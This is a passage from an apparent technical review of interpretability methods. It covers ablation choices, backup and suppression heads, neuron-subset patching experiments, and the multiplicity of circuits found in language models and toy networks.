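Ahmad and colleagues best checked their choice of components by applying the method to a circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers had already described. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and paired each sentence with a copy that swapped the two names.

Ten heads in the published circuit come after the core. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five documented backups and even the third name mover, head 10.0. Head 10.7, which suppresses predicted words, had the largest gain, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. None of the heads that the core cannot reach passed the same test.

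Two backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. The remaining head, 11.10, is the other suppressor, and its response was curved. This head depends on the core largely through 10.7, because once 10.7 has suppressed a name, 11.10 has less left to suppress. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight and its gain almost quadrupled.

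The dose scale also shows how uneven a standard ablation can be. Mean ablation gave both core heads a typical dose of about 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40 per cent of sentence pairs for head 9.6 and on 8 per cent for head 9.9.

A counterweight only has to contribute less as the core's signal gets stronger, so these results don't mean that the backups reduce the right name's lead. McDougall and colleagues found that the backups have no large negative effect in the intact model and add to the right name's lead once the name movers are ablated. In terms of the law, that means a positive own term and a negative gain. The name movers reduce the backups' contribution by making them attend less to the name being copied.

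### Telling opposition from a dormant backup

A negative gain alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations. In Gong and colleagues' toy model of a backup, the later head contributes 1 − q, where q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are missing. If q is the dose and falls gradually from 1 to 0, the contribution rises linearly. The head's own term is 1 and its gain is −1, so it is a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition. Yet it contributes nothing in the intact model and can completely replace the primary heads.

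Some of the measured components are close to this. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has an own term of +0.095 and a gain of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 logits once the core's signal is gone. In Llama, 11 of the 18 counterweights have fitted contributions within about 0.002 logits of zero in the intact model, although their gains are tiny too. Ahmad and colleagues would say that such a component supports the answer by itself and that the core cancels that support. Others would call it a backup that the core keeps idle. Both descriptions predict the same numbers for doses between 0 and +1.

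Other measurements can separate a component that only opposes the signal from one that is dormant:

| What the researcher does | Component that only opposes the signal | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Removes it from the intact model | The score rises | The score stays the same |
| Strengthens the signal beyond normal | It opposes the signal more | It stays idle |
| Weakens the signal gradually | Its opposition shrinks steadily | It stays idle up to a threshold, or its support rises steadily from zero |
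| Removes the signal completely | It contributes nothing | It supports the answer |

Several known components give the first result in the middle column. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found "canceller" heads in three Pythia models that suppress the correct answer when the prompt contains examples of a task. Removing them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. For the second row, Ahmad and colleagues tested no dose above +1. The nearest evidence comes from Patrawala and colleagues, who found that doubling a layer's output made the next layer counteract it more strongly.

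The Mistral neuron from layer 31 fits neither column exactly. It opposes the right answer in the intact model and still does at dose 0, because only about half of its opposition depends on the core. Each account is partly right about the backups in GPT-2 small. The five that follow the law already respond to the name movers in the intact model, as Ahmad and colleagues' theory requires, and they can also supply the answer once the name movers are gone, as a backup should.

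Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a fully dormant backup, a component that has no connection with the signal in the intact model and activates only after an ablation.

### Reading a failed remove test

The difference matters when a researcher removes a component and the behaviour changes less than expected. Suppose again that an early component writes 10 points towards the right answer. A later component could be a backup, which adds 7 points when the early one is missing, or a counterweight, which always subtracts 70 per cent of what the early one writes.

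| Components removed | Score with the backup | Score with the counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 |
| Early component | 7 | 0 |
| Later component | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing the early component lowers performance by 3 points in both networks. The interaction between the two components is also +7 in both, so a positive interaction does not show that a network has a backup component.

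With the backup, the behaviour survives the removal, and the researcher should conclude that the early component was one of two possible sources. Finding every place that can produce the behaviour means searching for the backup and removing both. With the counterweight, the network had only 3 points in total, so removing the early component eliminates the behaviour. The remove test correctly measures the component's net effect, which looks weak only when compared with the 10 points the component writes.

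Opposition can therefore explain why ablating a component has a smaller effect than its direct contribution would suggest, but it cannot by itself explain why a behaviour survives, because something else must also support the right answer. GPT-2 small still completes the sentence without its name movers because other heads also write the name, though weaker suppression accounts for part of the repair.

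A loss of suppression can also explain only a limited amount of repair, because heads that stop suppressing restore at most what they were subtracting. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that the suppressing heads subtract 0.41 logits in the intact model. Their largest-effect ablation of ten heads was followed by 0.97 logits of repair, more than twice as much.

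## Testing all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Even if no later component compensates for an ablation, a remove test that breaks the behaviour doesn't show how much of the removed set mattered or what it contributed. Both questions came up in a recent demonstration with a riddle about *The Lion King*.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models individually. In one example, Qwen3-32B reads a riddle about the Pride Lands and answers "Scar". When a group of 18 neurons is removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91, so the effect depends on which neurons are removed.

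Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts that the effect is real but asks whether 17, ten or four of the neurons would have been enough, and whether four completely different ones would have worked as well. The 32B model was too large for Yavuz's hardware, so the study used groups of 12 neurons in four models with between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz measured the effect of all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of each group, including the empty one. The study did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so its results neither confirm nor refute the original example.

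### A constant that the answer depends on

In the first of two experiments, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The score was the margin, the right letter's logit minus the wrong one's. For each question, Yavuz picked the six neurons that had the largest measured effect when zeroed, then added the next six according to a gradient estimate. Yavuz made all the changes at the last token of the prompt.

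| Neurons | Replacement value | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 random | Zero | 0% |
| 12 selected | Zero | 27% |
| 12 selected | Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| 12 selected | Value from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| 12 selected | Value from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |

The first two rows suggest that the selected neurons are part of the mechanism that answers the question. They also passed other common checks. The effect of zeroing a subset was almost exactly the sum of the effects of zeroing its neurons individually, and the subsets kept nearly the same ranking when Yavuz rephrased the question. Zeroing the group on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24 per cent.

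The last three rows are some evidence that the neurons did not indicate that Paris was the right answer or that A was the right letter. If they had, substituting their values from a question with a different answer should have misled the model, but the margin barely changed. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the two options, so it evidently was not just promoting one letter.

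The explanation is that these neurons do nearly the same thing on every question. A neuron's activation on question x is

a(x) = c + v(x),

where c is constant across the questions and v(x) varies between them. The typical activation was 2.53 in size, while the typical distance from a neuron's average was only 0.12. Zeroing a neuron removes both parts, but replacing it with its average changes only v(x), a change about a twentieth as large. If the damage is proportional to the change, we would expect the margin to fall by only about 1 per cent.

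A constant can't tell the model which answer is right, but the model may still need it to use information from elsewhere. Suppose a later neuron computes

ReLU(s + c − 2).

Here s is 1 if the right answer is A and 0 if it is B. The output of the neuron under test, c, is always 2, so the later neuron outputs s. Setting c to zero makes the later neuron output 0 for both answers, so the remove test correctly shows that the model depends on c. But the information about the answer is entirely in s. Replacing c with its value from another question changes nothing, because c is 2 there as well.

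Yavuz did not find out what the constant does in Qwen. Yavuz tested the neurons on only ten similar questions, so the constant may be specific to capital questions or to this two-option format.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes a similar case in a tiny transformer. Researchers compiled the model from a program instead of training it, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions. Zeroing this connection breaks the model, but resampling it has no effect because the positions are the same for every input.

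An earlier study included the connection in the correct circuit and judged three search algorithms by whether they found it. All three used resampling or an approximation of it, and none recovered the whole circuit. When the later paper defined the correct circuit by resampling and had the algorithms search over connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

### Scores that depend on the replacement value

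The same paper shows how far these choices can change a real circuit's score. Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit scored 87 per cent on their keep test, but other reasonable versions of the test gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, while using resampled values instead of means generally lowered it. Ablating heads at every position in the sentence, rather than only at those outside the circuit, also lowered it.

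Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a substantially higher score than averaging the logit differences first. Scores on individual prompts varied widely. A few were in the tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the intact model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts.

The paper concludes that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation tests only how the model picks the right name, whereas zero ablation also tests the mechanism that makes it output a name at all. Similarly, zeroing neurons in Yavuz's experiment tests what the model needs to answer a two-option question about capitals, while replacing their values with those from other questions tests what leads it to choose Paris.

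Li and Janson aim for a more standard measure of importance. Their optimal ablation replaces a component A with the least harmful constant,

a\* = argminₐ E[L(Mₐ(X), M(X))].

M(X) is the intact model's output on input X, Mₐ(X) is its output with A set to a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No replacement chosen without looking at the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. A random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damage done by fixed values, so it can't be lower than the minimum. Any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing (false information), because the optimal constant gives the model no information about the input either.

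Li and Janson measured this on the name task in GPT-2 small. For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. By this measure, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the replacement value.

Optimal ablation also makes Wang and colleagues' circuit look better. With the three other methods that Li and Janson compared, a search algorithm found smaller circuits that did about 85 per cent less damage than the hand-built one. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29 per cent less damage. Wang and colleagues had apparently found most of the important connections, and the other methods were penalising the circuit for the values they inserted around it.

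This method would probably class Yavuz's twelve neurons as unimportant, because replacing them with their average does almost no harm and the best constant should do no more harm than that. This classification is correct if importance means carrying information about the question. But it would not show that the model depends on the constant, which a researcher would need to know before deleting the neurons.

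### From Scar to Simba

For the second experiment, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, chosen so that a wrong answer would be informative. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model must first identify Simba (the bridge) and then Scar (the answer). Each question came with a simpler one that asks only for the bridge, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

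Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B answered nearly all the single steps correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1 over the bridge, and for each question chose 12 neurons by how much patching them reduced that margin. Patching copied the neurons' activations from the simpler question into the run on the combined one. An answer "flips" if the bridge's logit ends up higher than the right answer's.

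| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated answers that begin with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset, by question | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset for *The Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |
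| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The patch reproduced the shift from Scar to Simba in all three models. It also made Qwen answer "Kenya" instead of "Africa" when asked for the continent of the country whose capital is Nairobi. The patch typically lowered the right answer's logit by 3.7 and raised the bridge's by 4.1.

Substituting values from other questions, which had revealed the constant in the first experiment, had a large effect here. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a different two-step question, the margin fell by 85 to 92 per cent, depending on the model. Activations from the matching simpler question reduced it by 152 to 189 per cent; a reduction above 100 per cent flips the answer. The neurons do respond to the question, but about half of the effect does not require the matching bridge, so Yavuz doesn't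 claim that they encode only the bridge.

The groups were also much more specific to their own questions. Yavuz applied each group to other two-step questions, taking the activations from the simpler question that matched the new one. This lowered the margin by only 9 to 18 per cent. In the first experiment, the group worked almost as well on new questions. That result reflected the constant, though it could have been mistaken for evidence of a general mechanism.

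### Disjoint subsets that flip the same answer

Flipping an answer rarely required all 12 neurons. A single neuron was enough for 8 of the 28 flipped questions, and for 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. These alternatives all come from one selected group of neurons, so they don't show whether the whole network contains several circuits for the task.

Patching either subset destroys the right answer, so the model can answer "Scar" only if both subsets stay close enough to their normal values, as with an AND gate. Finding several subsets that each change an answer therefore isn't evidence that the model has several ways to produce it. The subsets also aren't spares like GPT-2 small's backup name movers, which can supply the right answer when the name movers are gone. Overall, patching a subset had about 80 per cent of the sum of its neurons' separate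 effects, so the interaction was slightly negative, whereas backups give a positive one.

Two disjoint subsets can each flip the answer even if the network has no special structure. Suppose patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.6. If the margin starts at 3, any six neurons flip the answer, and so do the remaining six. If it starts at 4, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. The group therefore looks divisible only at the lower starting margin, even though the neurons behave identically in both cases.

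Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Disjoint flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a starting margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. The finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen. The questions with large margins may also differ from the rest in ways other than confidence.

All of these proportions are rough because each model had at most 11 questions. Yavuz selected neurons mainly for their individual effects, so the method could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz also tested just one random group per question. The disjoint subsets passed the test on logits, but Yavuz did not check what the models would write with each one patched. Yavuz checked four of the four-neuron subsets that did make Qwen write "Simba", and all four shared the same two neurons.

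It may take more neurons to change a larger model's answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Yavuz's task may be easier to disrupt, since the small models often answer with the bridge even without a patch.

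### Circuits that other tasks need too

Yavuz compared each group's effects only on questions of the same kind. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether removing one task's circuit also damages performance on unrelated tasks. The study covers five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, name completion, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

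For each prompt, the researchers took the top 10 per cent of units as ranked by one of two gradient methods, EAP-IG and RelP. A task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared for at least half of its prompts. They built one set of circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks and another from single neurons, then scored each circuit in two ways:

- **Necessity** is the accuracy lost by zeroing the circuit, minus the accuracy lost by zeroing a random set of the same size and make-up, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.
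- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy that a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without each of the other five tasks' circuits, in percentage points.

| Units in the circuit | Ranking method | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
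| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Anyone who relied on necessity alone would be misled by the first row. Zeroing a task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks damaged the task far more than zeroing random ones, but zeroing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Removing such components breaks addition and other tasks too, so the remove test is weak evidence that addition in particular is located there.

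Changing the ranking method altered these circuits more than changing the task did. On average, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 per cent of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent.

Circuits of neurons were much more specific, and zeroing did not cause this. With mean ablation, the gaps rose to 36.1 and 30.7 points, and necessity was 0.49 and 0.45. The researchers took the means from altered prompts for the same task, which preserved any signal that is constant across the task. Ablating these circuits therefore removed a signal that varies between prompts, unlike ablating the neurons in Yavuz's first experiment.

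But the neurons that mattered also changed from one prompt to the next. Under EAP-IG, the task's circuit typically contained only 4 per cent of the neurons selected for a single prompt, compared with 89 per cent for heads and MLP blocks. On the name task, zeroing the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy.

The researchers studied this further in Gemma 2 2B, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into recurring patterns. Ablating the 256 features shared by most name-completion prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating each prompt's own most important features instead cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between prompts.

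## Searching one network for every circuit that works

A circuit search normally stops once it finds one circuit that passes its tests. To know whether that circuit is the only one, a researcher would have to test every other subset of the network's connections, and a network with n connections has 2ⁿ subsets. Testing them all is infeasible for GPT-2 small but possible for a network with a handful of neurons.

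### Enumerating circuits for a logic gate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks to compute logic gates. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran every possible circuit without the network's other neurons and connections, and found 85 that made no errors, which they called perfect.

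Interpreting a circuit meant assigning a logic gate to each of its neurons. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 0.7. Both labels fit the neuron's activations, although each restricts which gates the later neurons can be. Perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

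Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and they counted 56 such formulas. To test whether some neurons carry out the step "A or B", they ran the network on two inputs and copied those neurons' activations from one run into the other. If the neurons do carry out that step, the output should change exactly as it would in the algorithm if the step took its value from the other input. They tried two of the algorithms and found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed every such test, with some for each algorithm.

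They then repeated both searches on many networks of different sizes.

| Search | Explanations of the XOR network | Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 45,543 | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 159 | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match with an algorithm. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the choice to one. The medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits containing more than about 70 per cent of the network. But two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, so 85 perfect circuits may include several versions of the same mechanism.

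The behaviour in these experiments is also very simple. A two-input gate has only four cases to get right, apart from some added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as gates were added, up to about four. A language model has far more components than these networks, which should increase the number of working circuits, but it also has to perform many more tasks, which should reduce it. We can't tell from these toy results which effect is larger.

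The most realistic network they tested distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that work. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could be joined to each of these, so if the whole network has one working circuit, it has at least 3,209.

### Sets of edges with the same total

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that language models have many circuits for the same task, some of which share very few edges. They support this partly with a mathematical argument about sums. (Chen, Yang and colleagues, who studied logic gates in GPT-2 small, are a different team.)

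Suppose ten edges raise the logit of the right answer by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The pairs 1 and 9, 2 and 8, 3 and 7, and 4 and 6 each add up to 10, and no two pairs share an edge. When there are many more sets than possible totals, some sets must have the same total. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten edges, but their totals all lie between 15 and 40. That allows only 26 different totals, so at least one must belong to ten or more sets.

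Chen, Jin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a transformer. They assume that the logits produced by a circuit C on a prompt x are approximately a sum,

z_C(x) ≈ z₀(x) + Σ J_e(x), summed over the edges e in C.

Here z₀ is a reference value that is the same for every circuit, and J_e is the fixed contribution of edge e. The argument then has four steps:

1. Count the circuits. If the model has E edges, there are "E choose s" circuits with s edges.
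2. Divide the possible outputs into boxes. If no edge changes any logit by more than B, each total lies between −sB and sB. With boxes of width δ, there are at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D boxes, where D is the number of logits compared on each prompt times the number of prompts.
3. If there are more circuits than boxes, two circuits must fall into the same box. Their logits then differ by at most δ on every prompt.
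4. If the average box holds more circuits than could overlap heavily with any one circuit, some box must contain two circuits with little overlap.

A circuit can give the same answer as the model even if its logits differ slightly. If the model's highest logit is at least γ above its second highest, and each of the circuit's logits is within γ/2 of the model's, the circuit picks the same token.

The argument makes low-overlap circuits plausible, but it doesn't prove that a real model has them. Steps 3 and 4 show only that two circuits give matching answers, which could both be wrong. The argument separately assumes that both circuits stay close to the full model. It also assumes that each component's contribution is fixed, but the earlier sections described many components whose contribution depends on what else is intact.

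A match is also harder to guarantee with more prompts. In the example with ten edges, a second prompt would give every edge a second contribution, so two sets would have to match on both totals. With 26 possibilities for each total, there could be 676 combinations for only 252 sets, and a match would no longer be guaranteed. The proof counts 156 edges in GPT-2 small, one for each attention head and MLP, which give at most about 2¹⁵² circuits of any one size. Even with one number to match per prompt and only ten boxes for each number, a match is guaranteed only up to about 45 prompts.

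The experiments divide GPT-2 small more finely, into about 32,500 edges, which allows many more possible circuits. There are roughly 2⁷²⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,158 of these edges, enough for about 2,200 prompts under the same assumptions. The name-completion task still has far more possible prompts than that.

### Two circuits for the name-completion task

The experiments do not depend on the proof. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for circuits by giving every edge an adjustable score and gradually settling on which edges to keep. The search rewards circuits that have few edges, do the task alone, and leave the rest of the model unable to do it when removed. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its edges. They tested each circuit by setting all the other edges to zero.

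On the name-completion task, the search found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each circuit alone gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. The edges outside each circuit did so only about 46 per cent of the time, a little worse than guessing. The two circuits shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, and the circuits had accuracies above 91 per cent.

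The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. The difference from chance is much clearer across many circuits. In 20 searches for the name task, the circuits averaged 929 edges, and all 20 shared 11 edges. Twenty random sets of that size would almost never share even one edge. Those 11 edges alone achieved over 90 per cent accuracy.

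Chen, Jin and colleagues then reduced the 11 edges to three, which form a single chain from the input to the first MLP, then to attention head 10.7, then to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the network still picked the right name 86.7 per cent of the time.

Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the right name's logit in the intact model. In the chain, it may help by lowering the wrong name's logit more. The chain supplies only the content that the head copies, not the inputs to its queries and keys, so the head should attend about equally to every word. It lowers the logits of the words it attends to, and the wrong name occurs twice. If this explanation is right, the chain solves the task by a shortcut that the intact model does not rely on. Measuring accuracy can't reveal the shortcut, because an answer counts as correct even if the right name's logit is only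 slightly higher.

A stricter objective reduces the variety of circuits found. Chen, Jin and colleagues also ran EdgePruning, the mask-learning algorithm described earlier, with two objectives. When the objective required only the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits for the name task overlapped by 6 per cent. When it required matching the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34 per cent. They suspect that the second objective favours edges that preserve the output in general, whether or not those edges matter to the task. But the result also fits the pattern in the logic-gate networks, where fewer explanations remained when the network had more to compute.

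Some of the variety comes from arbitrary choices in the search. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, has to consider the heads of a layer in some order, although that order doesn't affect the model's output. Changing the order changed which circuit ACDC found. In one set of runs, the circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish their result from backup heads and the hydra effect, in which components take over after an ablation. They say their alternative circuits are already active in the intact model. The components are active, but testing a circuit of 1,158 edges means setting the other 31,000 or so to zero. The same edges may behave differently when everything else is running, and the three-edge chain is probably an example.

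### Starting the search somewhere else

A penalty for overlap pushes a search towards unusual circuits. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found alternative circuits without using such a penalty. Oskin studied single predictions in a newly trained model with the same design as GPT-2 small, which has 46,080 components if we count each neuron and each channel of each attention head separately. At the position of the prediction, Oskin kept a small set of components and set all the others to zero, but left the model intact at earlier positions.

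The median sufficient set had eight components. Eight random components produced the right token on none of the 115 predictions tested, and the eight that contributed most to that token's logit produced it 7 per cent of the time. These figures exclude the 12 per cent of predictions that the model got right with no components at that position.

The search normally began with components whose removal changed the prediction. It added components that supplied inputs to the current set until the prediction returned, then removed any that weren't needed to preserve it. Oskin also ran the search from random sets to see whether the result depended on the starting point. The random starts succeeded on 85 per cent of predictions, compared with 89 per cent for the normal start, and gave sets of the same median size.

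Where both searches succeeded, their sets had an overlap of 0.31, compared with 0.0004 for random sets of the same sizes. Overlap is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in at least one set. About half the pairs shared at least half of their components, but a fifth shared none. Oskin concludes that such predictions are overdetermined, meaning that they have more than one sufficient cause.

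These sets overlap much more than the name-task circuits do, so most of these predictions have something closer to a common set of components. Even two sets with no components in common may use the results of the same earlier computation, because Oskin left the whole model running at earlier positions and the attention channels in both sets can still read from them. Such pairs show that the last stage of a prediction can run in more than one way, but they don't show that the model has two complete mechanisms.

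### Different edges that do the same job

A search can find many circuits even when the model has only one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues this using a copying task. The model reads a random sequence of words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the sequence again, and must produce the word that came next the first time. The prompts covered five conditions, one for each of four levels of word frequency in the training data and one mixing all four. Running ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

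The circuits varied so much from one search to the next that word frequency added little to the differences between them. In the 1.4B model, circuits for two different frequency conditions had an average overlap of only 0.37, which could look like specialisation. When the researchers repeated the search within one condition, using fresh prompts, the average overlap was still only 0.39.

To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own, depending on the model. Edges that specifically handled rare words, for example, would have helped mainly with rare words. The edges common to all five conditions were not enough by themselves, especially in the largest model, where they achieved 14 per cent of a full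 circuit's accuracy. Adding every edge found in at least three conditions made up at least 99 per cent of the shortfall in the four larger models.

The common edges also make sense as a mechanism. They connect an unusually large share of the model's previous-token and induction heads, the types of head that detect the repeated name in GPT-2 small. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads that attended to the word to be copied were in this common core.

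A method that never detects different mechanisms would give the same result, so the researchers tested theirs on a case where they knew the answer. They trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised pair, with the prompt's first token determining which applied. Ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers and recall on the MLPs in those layers. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches under the same rule, and edges specific to one rule contributed nothing to the other.

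The researchers also repeated the main experiment on subject–verb agreement, where a model chooses between "is" and "are". The circuits again differed in structure but worked almost equally well across word frequencies.

These results show that low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, and that testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative than comparing lists of edges. Because the results cover only variation in word frequency, they do not show that all of the low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small are versions of a single mechanism.

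### What working circuits have to share

The remove test gives another reason to expect shared parts. Removing a single copying circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits. For each of the other six, the model got one of 225 prompts right.

Removing a circuit is the same experiment as keeping only the edges outside it, so the edges outside each of these circuits cannot do the task. If keeping more edges never makes performance worse, no subset of those outside edges can do the task either, so any other working circuit must share at least one edge with each of these circuits.

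On the same assumption, the overlap penalty could reduce the number of edges shared by the two name-task circuits but could not bring it to zero, because the search also rewarded each circuit for leaving a remainder that fails. Some or all of the 96 shared edges would then be essential to both circuits.

Every pair of circuits can have a part in common even if no part is in all of them. Suppose a task needs any two of three edges, a, b and c. The smallest working circuits are ab, bc and ac. Removing any one circuit leaves a single edge, which is not enough, so each circuit is both necessary and sufficient. Each pair of circuits shares an edge, but no edge is in all three, so the model can do without any single edge.

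Chen, Jin and colleagues found this pattern in their three-edge chain. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. They conclude that none of the edges is indispensable. The comparison with a, b and c is imperfect because the edges form a chain, and one cut should disable a chain as completely as three. The extra damage from a second cut must come from something else these edges do, which the researchers did not trace.

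Removing all three edges of the chain from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy on the name task to 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. When the researchers barred a new search from using any of the three, it found no circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy. The search succeeded only when they split the task in two by the order in which the sentences introduce the names. It then found sparse circuits for each half that did not use the chain. Whether the chain is necessary therefore depends on how broadly the researcher defines the behaviour.

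This reasoning assumes that intact edges never do harm, which is false for the name task. Without the three edges, GPT-2 small scored 31 per cent where guessing would give 50, so the rest of the model favoured the wrong name. A second circuit could exist in that remainder but have its effect outweighed by other components. Oskin's failed searches also cast doubt on the assumption, since they had assembled an average of 489 components, many times the size of a typical sufficient set, and still did not produce the right token.

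The same argument applies to Oskin's disjoint sets. If either set can produce a token on its own, and extra components do no harm, removing one set should leave the model's prediction unchanged, but removing both might change it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that ablating several circuits together would show whether a model has independent routes to the same answer, but leaves this question open for the copying task.

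### Training a network with fewer connections

Circuits may be hard to pin down because ordinary networks mix many computations together. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to avoid this problem by training models with very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

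They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks that each required a simple choice, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance. On average, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

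The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and nine connections. An early MLP has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another whose sign indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where that output determines the closing mark.

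The circuits passed both tests. Performance survived when Gao and colleagues replaced every node outside a circuit with its average over the training data, and suffered badly when they ablated only the circuit. They also used one explanation to predict mistakes. A model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so its estimate of the depth should weaken as the list gets longer. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than either ablation test, because an explanation that merely fitted the original prompts would not be expected to predict these failures.

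The method still has several weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges:

- After pruning a model to a circuit, Gao and colleagues rescaled and shifted its final logits to improve its performance, and they are unsure whether this is a principled thing to do. The keep test therefore measures the circuit plus a small correction.
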